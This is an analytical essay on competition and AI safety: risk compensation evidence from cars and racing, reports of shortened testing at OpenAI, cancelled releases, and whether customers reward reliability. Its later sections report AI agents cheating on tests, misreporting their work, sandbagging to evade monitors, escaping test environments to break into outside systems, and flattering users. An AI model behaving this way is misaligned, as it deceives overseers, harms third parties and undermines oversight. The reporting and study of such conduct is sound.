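Economists have argued about risk compensation in cars for half a century. From the late 1960s, US regulations required new cars to have seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. But *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) found that drivers' behaviour had cancelled out virtually the whole benefit. The data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

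Later researchers mostly found a smaller offset. In *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, Robertson objected that Peltzman had used inappropriate combined death rates and poor proxy measures. When he modified the model to address these problems, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from safety devices far outweighed it. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

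Seat belt laws provide a better test, because US states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belted drivers take more risks.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that work and extended it to 1983–2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles did not rise in most of the analyses. They did rise in a few, particularly when the researchers gave populous states more weight and looked at states that had strengthened an existing law, so a small offset is still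 possible.

Airbags and antilock brakes are the main exception. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Mannering, Maheshri and Winston, 2006) found that neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. Antilock brakes help drivers keep control, so they may make fast driving feel safer in a way that seat belts do not. However, the lack of a significant effect does not prove that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit.

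In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman now calls his study a "primitive piece of work" but still defends the theory. He says his critics accept that drivers respond to safety devices and disagree only about how much they respond.

### Drivers who race for a prize

Professional racing drivers compete directly, as AI companies do, whereas ordinary drivers gain little by overtaking one another. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, became more reckless as their cars became safer. A 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Jayski's *Study* (2007) reports that total injuries still fell because the better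 protection outweighed the extra accidents.

If 2% more reckless driving causes 2% more accidents, and each accident is 10% less likely to injure someone, injuries fall to 1.02 × 0.90, or about 92%, of their former level. The extra recklessness would offset roughly a fifth of the safety gain.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers' behavior offset the full benefit of safety changes between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

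The larger effects among racing drivers are consistent with competition strengthening risk compensation, but they do not prove it. People who choose to race for a living differ from ordinary motorists in other ways, and the two racing series gave very different results. Gan's estimate of a quarter to a third falls between them, which is mildly reassuring but could be a coincidence.

### How far AI developers resemble drivers

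A driver who takes more risks may die as a result, but the people who run an AI company usually bear much less of the harm from an ordinary accident. So they have less reason to turn a safety improvement into fewer accidents instead of taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation similarly lists harm to outsiders and the absence of regulation among the conditions that make new technologies more prone to risk compensation. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR rule meant to protect drivers led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

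Ordinary drivers also face speed limits, which act somewhat like a legal performance boundary by restricting how much of a safety gain drivers can turn into speed. Without such a boundary, AI developers might give up more of a safety gain than motorists did after the seat-belt laws.

However, a developer has no reason to undo safety work that also improves its product. Seat belts don't improve a car's performance, so the evidence from cars may overstate the problem for everyday reliability.

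The most important difference may be that researchers can count thousands of crashes to work out what a seat belt does, while an AI developer often has to guess how much a new method has reduced the chance of a rare disaster. In the example of the two companies, suppose both believe that a new method has cut the fixed part of the risk from 40% to 10%, when it has cut it only to 35%. Each will raise its performance from 20 units to 30, and the total risk will rise from 60% to 65%. Better ways of measuring safety would prevent that mistake, even if they didn't make the AI itself safer.

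## Reports of shortened safety testing at AI companies

Competition may lead developers to spend less time on pre-deployment testing. Outsiders rarely know how long a company tests a model, so most of the evidence comes from employees and outside testers who thought they had too little time. Most of the detailed complaints concern OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, AI companies made news more often for delaying releases.

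### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week. The tests checked for catastrophic dangers, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI had recently promised to run such tests under a new policy, the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o, released that May, was its first major chance to apply the policy.

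According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken place in one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", which makes this better evidence than most leaks. But he said a week was long enough to complete the tests. Staff had done dry runs beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said OpenAI would allow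 more time in future.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Nobody in the article names a test that OpenAI left out, and even the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI mainly cut the time for considering the results. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal board that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have only a short time to analyse them.

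The team also planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. This was a sensible way to keep the launch date without releasing an unsafe model. It would have worked less well if the results had been ambiguous, because testers would have needed more time to investigate them.

### "Just days" for o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Testers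 of GPT-4, released in 2023, had up to six months.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats some of the testers' comments. One person who knew the work on o3 said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the hurry "a recipe for disaster". Another said testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of testing.

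The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI seemed to have dropped one kind of test for its newer models. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can fine-tune it (train it further on relevant material) and then test it again. Without this step, a model may seem harmless only because it refuses to answer or has not been trained for the task. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had done them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but none for a fine-tuned version of any newer model.

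Anyone can check this part of the complaint because it depends on a published document, not an insider's impression. It mostly concerns misuse risk, but the same shortcut could also hide abilities that make accidents worse, such as skill at breaking into computers.

OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuned tests, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI released o3 that month and wrote in the system card that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and placed the model below the "High" danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

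METR, which also tested o3, made a milder version of the complaint on the record. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes its statement that it had worked "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task. METR thought that more effort could have produced higher scores. A low score was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared, though this does not show that o3 was above OpenAI's threshold. METR added that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risk by itself.

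### Tests of earlier versions

A company can save time by testing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training is finished. METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025, and outside testers of o1 had also worked on an earlier version.

A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the released model was bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

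Both may be right, because two versions of a model can have almost the same average scores and still behave differently in the rare situations that cause accidents. OpenAI could settle the matter for a given model by repeating a sample of the tests on the final version and publishing both sets of results. If automation has made testing as quick as the company says, this should take little time.

### Safety documents that came late

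Reports about other developers mainly concern safety documents that they published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short document that includes safety results, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a model card until August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

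A company may finish its tests on time and write them up slowly, so a late document does not prove that the testing was late or short. However, outsiders cannot tell which happened until they see the document, and by then people are already using the model. For the first few weeks, a customer who wanted to avoid a poorly tested model would have had no basis for judging how well the model had been tested.

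OpenAI now argues for writing some of these documents much earlier. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from practice tasks. The paper describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

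### What the reported times measure

| Model | Reported time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Up to six months | Time testers had before release | Windows Central |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic dangers | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | One week | METR's access to an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 (2025) | Days, and under a week for some | Time for staff and outside testers | City AM |

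These figures leave out how many people tested the model, how many times they ran it and how much computing power they used. A hundred people can do more in a week than two people can in six months. OpenAI also said when it launched GPT-4 that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned, so the six-month figure probably includes time for fixes, and the fall to a few days overstates how much testing OpenAI gave up. A real reduction is still likely, because eight people described the same trend.

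Testers can be short of time even without a launch deadline. METR spent roughly one workday per model drawing out the abilities of several already public models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and warned that better scaffolds might reveal much more.

The evidence that competition caused the cuts is weaker than the evidence that the cuts happened. The Decoder reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But the tester who called the hurry "a recipe for disaster" attributed it to demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A company without rivals would also want to meet demand quickly. For GPT-4o, the Post's sources blamed a date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen, and the article does not say that they chose it because of a particular rival.

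The public hears only about companies whose employees talk to reporters. Most of the reports are about OpenAI, which might mean that it tested less carefully than others or just that more of its staff were unhappy and willing to say so. Another company could have cut its testing more than OpenAI did without the public hearing about it. Many employees had signed confidentiality agreements, and in June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from these agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public.

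### What a shorter schedule removes

Hurried testers can still run their standard tests, but they are more likely to skip the work before and after them, such as preparing a fine-tuned version of the model, following up a strange result, or retesting after a fix.

Suppose a full round of tests takes five days and a typical fix takes three. If testers find a fault in the first round, engineers can fix it by day eight, and testers can confirm the fix by day 13. A company that plans to launch after a week has to release the model with a known fault, use an older version or delay the launch.

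Now suppose that automation cuts the round of tests from five days to one. The company can then test, fix and retest in five days, with two days to spare. So OpenAI's argument for automation is serious if the one-day tests find the same faults as the five-day tests.

Companies also need time to decide how to respond to test results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Automation does little to speed up these decisions. If the results arrive the day before a launch, all three groups have to consider them while the company is already preparing to sell the product.

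Shortened testing affects outside testers most, because they usually start last and have to learn how a new model works. OpenAI has begun to give them better access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. This could ease the problem of short schedules if the assessors begin well before a release. A developer can also start its own tests earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release, and a company that has watched a model closely in internal use has less to learn in the final week before release.

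### Whether automated tests can replace time

AI companies seem unlikely to return to six months of testing, because a rival that kept developing AI would roughly triple its models' time horizon in that period. Much therefore depends on how good automated tests are.

Automated tests are easy to repeat after every fix, but they are weaker at finding problems that nobody thought to test for.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra gave some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws, so an automated test can surprise the people who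 run it. But OpenAI also had experts test the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI weighed all this evidence before concluding that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

In an earlier case, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it made the model flatter users excessively. The company said that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both produced good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Running the automated tests more times would not have helped, because none of them measured flattery.

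Faster testing also does not help if a model can hide its abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, though this does not show that it would do so without being told to.

A direct comparison could settle whether faster testing is as good, which Heidecke's assurance about balance cannot. A developer would give the same model to an automated system for a few days and to a team of experts for a few months, without letting either see the other's results. If the automated system found 40 faults and the experts found 20, with 16 on both lists, the automated system would have caught 80% of what the experts found. If the two searches were independent, it should also have caught about 80% of all the model's faults, which puts the total at about 40/0.8 = 50. The two searches would have found 44 different faults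 between them, so about six would remain undetected.

The true number would probably be higher, because faults that are hard for experts to find are often hard for a computer to find too. The developer would also need to report how serious the four missed faults were, since one of them could matter more than the other 16. An easier check would be to review the failures users report after a release and identify which ones the older, slower process would have caught.

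### GPT-6.1 Astra and other delayed releases

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety standards are not simply collapsing. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had cancelled the launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

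The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

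Both faults are accident risks, and OpenAI found them in time through its own tests. Because of its researchers' findings, the company gave up a commercial launch that was at most weeks away. Test results can therefore stop a launch even at a company with close competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition always overrides safety concerns.

Still, this decision probably did OpenAI less commercial harm than most delays would. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra was 25 days old when OpenAI cancelled its successor, and customers also had GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released the week before. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Customers would also have noticed and disliked the faults, which gave the company a commercial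 reason to hold the model back. Holding back a model would be much harder if its fault were rare but catastrophic and the company had no newer product to sell in the meantime.

OpenAI's standard for releasing a model is also unclear. It released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, which sounds similar to GPT-6.1's dishonesty. GPT-6.1 may have been far worse, but Jain only described its faults to the newspaper in words. Without comparable scores, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models.

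Companies have delayed other models as well. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights (its internal numbers) anyone would be able to download. It was the second delay in four weeks, and the company wanted more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a rival open model, Kimi K2, on the day of the announcement, as Samaa TV reported, but OpenAI did not cancel the delay.

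In August 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, mainly because hackers might misuse it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had released a safer version of its Mythos model in June, a release it called "deliberately more conservative".

In each of these delays, either the danger was plain to see or the company could not have reversed the release. The complaints about GPT-4o and o3 concern dangers that nobody had found and that more time might or might not have revealed. Companies may well be better at responding to bad results than at continuing to test when the early results look good. Zeff calls the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case, although outsiders cannot count the models that companies drop before announcing them.

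### Whether shortened testing has caused an accident

No public investigation has traced an AI accident to a shortened testing schedule. The closest case is a lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch it before Google announced new products. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

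Even if the allegation about the schedule is right, longer tests might not have saved him. The tests in the Post's report covered catastrophic dangers such as help with weapons. Testers could have spent six months on those without learning how the model responds to a suicidal teenager over hundreds of messages. To establish the link, someone would have to show that the early launch prevented a test of such conversations that OpenAI had planned or would have added.

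The main accidents of 2026 happened during tests, so rushed testing does not explain them well. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools, and describes the stronger isolation the company has since introduced. Anthropic's models reached real computers from badly configured test environments. Extra weeks of the same testing would have given the models more chances to do harm.

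Both companies responded by testing less for a while. Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI's technical staff said at a conference in August that they had slowed their testing while they improved security. This was the cautious choice in the circumstances, but it would have counted against the companies if they were judged only by hours of testing. OpenAI now estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and figures for testing time do not include that computing power.

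Competition might still have played a part, since a company in a hurry may also neglect the security of its test environments, but OpenAI has not said that it did. Most of the evidence needed to find out is private. Federal investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash from the car's records, but the public accounts of AI models' failures come largely from the companies that built them. Until independent investigators can see the test schedules and the internal messages about them, the lack of an accident traced to shortened testing is only weak evidence that shortened testing is safe.

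## Whether customers' demand for reliable products is enough

Customers can give a developer a reason to prevent accidents even if no investigator examines its testing. A business can cancel its subscription if a coding agent deletes its database, and a developer that expects this will test more carefully. If enough customers would cancel, the revenue a developer keeps by preventing accidents will cover the cost of preventing them, and courts and regulators will have less need to intervene.

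### The "normal technology" argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that societies can manage most of its risks in familiar ways. They say the main responsibility for preventing accidents lies with developers and the businesses that deploy AI. In many cases, they write, "market forces will provide an adequate incentive", and where they don't, regulation should fill the gaps.

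The argument that customer demand is enough rests on how organisations adopt technology. AI that makes too many errors is not worth buying, and organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will switch it off, and its maker will have to redesign it, long before anyone gives it more responsibility.

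Training from human feedback is good evidence for the view that customer demand is enough, because developers adopted it without a law requiring them to. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT, which people preferred to GPT-3. Narayanan and Kapoor call alignment instrumental in the commercial use of language models.

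Some people go further and say that competition makes government intervention unnecessary or even harmful. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, calls this the "Let the Market Handle It" view and grants that it has some merit. Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold this view. They acknowledge that competition might be unusually fierce in AI, and that a very large company could do enormous damage before its customers put it out of business. Even an obscure company might lose control of an AI agent that copies itself.

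The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that worries about safety will keep adoption slow. The speed of adoption matters because a trial on minor tasks protects a customer only if it lasts long enough to reveal the faults. Frontier developers now replace their models within weeks or months, so a business may finish testing one version and then deploy the next.

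### Self-driving cars and social media

Companies have often competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. In each case, they say, companies could leave other people to bear the costs of poor safety, and customers found it hard to judge how safe a product was. This competition ended once regulation made companies bear those costs themselves.

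Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety helping a business is self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse accidents and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but they think it is too early to say how much this will cost the company.

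They believe that safety helped cause these companies' success or failure, and it probably did. But they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which only a regulator can take away. The example therefore supports a combination of market and regulatory pressure. Four companies are too few to separate the two effects, so the example doesn't show what customers would have achieved alone.

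Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more engaging, partly in response to TikTok, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they arguably gave too little weight to safety. When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone can see whose product was involved, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. But researchers still disagree about which harms social media feeds cause, so no company clearly takes the blame.

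An AI agent can resemble either industry. If it deletes a customer's database, the customer immediately knows which product to stop buying. But if it adds small faults to a program for months, the customer may never trace the resulting problems to the agent.

### What business buyers do about unreliable agents

The best independent evidence on buyers comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and surveyed people behind 86 agents in regular use or on trial. Reliability was the teams' biggest challenge. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models, mostly from frontier developers. These 17 considered the running costs negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the agents saved, so buyers like these can easily afford a more reliable model.

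However, they got much of their reliability by restricting the agents. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This prevents accidents, but the customer has to supervise the agent, and the developer gains only if customers prefer a model that needs less supervision. The sample also over-represents successful projects and the researchers' contacts. The interviews and survey ended in November 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

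Buyers also abandon agents that fail. *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* (Carey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in which 74% of large companies had withdrawn an agent already dealing with customers. Sinch, which commissioned the survey, sells communications software and has an interest in the subject. The figure is probably too high for businesses in general, since only 31% of organisations had any agent in regular use in early 2026, according to an S&P Global finding cited by Forkast.

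CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* reports that the leading reason for withdrawing an agent was exposure of personal data, cited by 31% of the companies that withdrew one. These companies acted only after some people's data had already leaked. Wrong answers and damage to the company's brand were the next most common reasons. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that in 16% of cases the company could not work out what had gone wrong. Companies with the most mature oversight of AI were more likely to have withdrawn an agent (81%), probably because they noticed more faults.

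A contract that made the developer pay for failures would be stronger evidence of demand than a survey, but businesses rarely publish their contracts.

### Market share and reliability

Developers have reason to fear losing customers. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts how many of its clients pay each AI developer. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 35.9% paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic in January 2026. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that by April, OpenAI's share had fallen to 32.3% and Anthropic's had risen to 34.4%. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, also found in January that 16% of businesses paid both companies, twice as many as a year earlier. Switching is especially easy for those businesses.

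But these customers were not necessarily looking for reliability. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* says that "Claude has gotten worse" and that users had recently suffered frequent outages. Anthropic took the lead anyway. Customers may put up with an unreliable product if it does the work well enough.

Ramp also points out that developers charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, so they earn more when customers use more tokens. A developer that charges this way also gets paid for failed attempts, which weakens its reason to prevent them.

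If customers rewarded reliability strongly, it should have improved roughly as fast as ability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that it had not. They tested 15 models released over two years and measured, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

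(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1, although both are right 90% of the time. Customers can work with the second agent more easily because they can learn which tasks not to give it.

A February 2026 study co-written by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect market forces to prevent many accidents, found that overall reliability barely improved over two years and that the leading developers' models had similar scores. Customers may have cared too little about reliability, or the problem may be too hard to solve quickly however much they care. The study predates the GPT-6 models.

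### How much of the harm a buyer will pay to prevent

Suppose a safer product reduces the chance of a failure by *p*, and the failure would cost the buyer *C*. A well-informed, risk-neutral buyer will pay up to *p* × *C* extra for the safer product.

If a safer product reduces the chance of a failure by one percentage point, and the failure would cost $10,000, the safer product is worth an extra $100. If $7,500 of that loss would fall on other people, the safer product is worth only an extra $25 to the buyer. A buyer who believes both products are equally safe will pay nothing extra for the safer one.

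Rare disasters widen the gap. Reducing the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a million prevents an average of $10,000 in harm. But a business with assets of $10 million cannot lose more than that, so the improvement is worth at most $10 to it. Many buyers together would pay more, but each benefits from the others' spending and has little reason to contribute. (Damages and insurance can change these sums.)

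### Failures that buyers cannot see

Even expert buyers can misjudge a product. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases doctors had already found. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed staff with false alarms.

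Cheating can also make a model look better to buyers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. A buyer who relied on the headline scores would have rewarded models for cheating.

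Customers cannot rely on asking a model whether it did something wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it examined. When asked afterwards, the models said their actions were wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

A buyer's own trial can also mislead if it tests one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If the record showed that a reviewer had accepted the teammate's cheat, 94% copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they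 had seen an empty record.

### Harm to outsiders and harm before any sale

Elaine Herzberg was not Uber's customer, so she could not have taken her business elsewhere. The same was true of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

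*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes later cases in which one agent faked identities to plant malware and another broke into a real website. A developer can cause such accidents with a model it has not yet sold. Customers can then punish the developer by avoiding its other products, but only if they hear about the accident. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been broken into, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. But a victim that had not noticed the break-in could not have warned anyone.

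Customers might still reduce these risks without intending to, by demanding reliable products. Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, as Faisal reports. If small and large failures share a cause, a developer that stops its agents from cheating on office work may also make them less dangerous elsewhere.

GPT-6 Astra is a reason not to rely on customers' demand for reliable products. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's office tests. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that block such attacks, so ordinary customers would have faced less danger. Still, the behaviour that office customers would notice had improved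 while a more dangerous kind had become worse.

### Products that please their users

Customers sometimes prefer the faulty product. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, had done well with trial users before OpenAI withdrew it. Training from human feedback can solve other problems, but it can also cause flattery, because people may give higher ratings to an answer that agrees with them.

Some recent models still behave this way. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a score of 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for "dark patterns" (manipulative tactics). These scores do not measure whether such behaviour helps to sell the model.

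Businesses have more reason than individuals to object to flattery. An employer pays for correct work and gains nothing when a chatbot flatters its staff, but someone who uses a chatbot for companionship may come back because of the flattery. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with social media is most worrying for companion chatbots.

### Comparing agents in public

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking in 20 models. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, including workplaces, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Faisal describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

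| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Buyers can use figures like these to reward reliability, at least for failures this common. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large for that. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train their models on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and so depends partly on the companies it ranks.

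A buyer who chose by the cheating test alone could still make a mistake. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The cheating test also cannot reveal a failure that happens once in a million tasks, and Vaid's experiments suggest that single agents' scores may be poor predictors of how teams of agents perform. Many buyers may not check test scores at all, since Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert opinion or on comparing versions in use.

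The worst scores show that a developer could release a model that cheated in more than half of these runs, and that neither its own standards nor the expected reaction of customers prevented this. This doesn't mean that customers do not care about cheating. The tracker was only days old when these figures appeared, so few buyers could have known them. Some buyers may also have had good reason to choose a model that scored poorly. Google's Flash models are its faster, cheaper line, and a business that checks every result may prefer a cheap agent that often cheats to an expensive one that rarely does.

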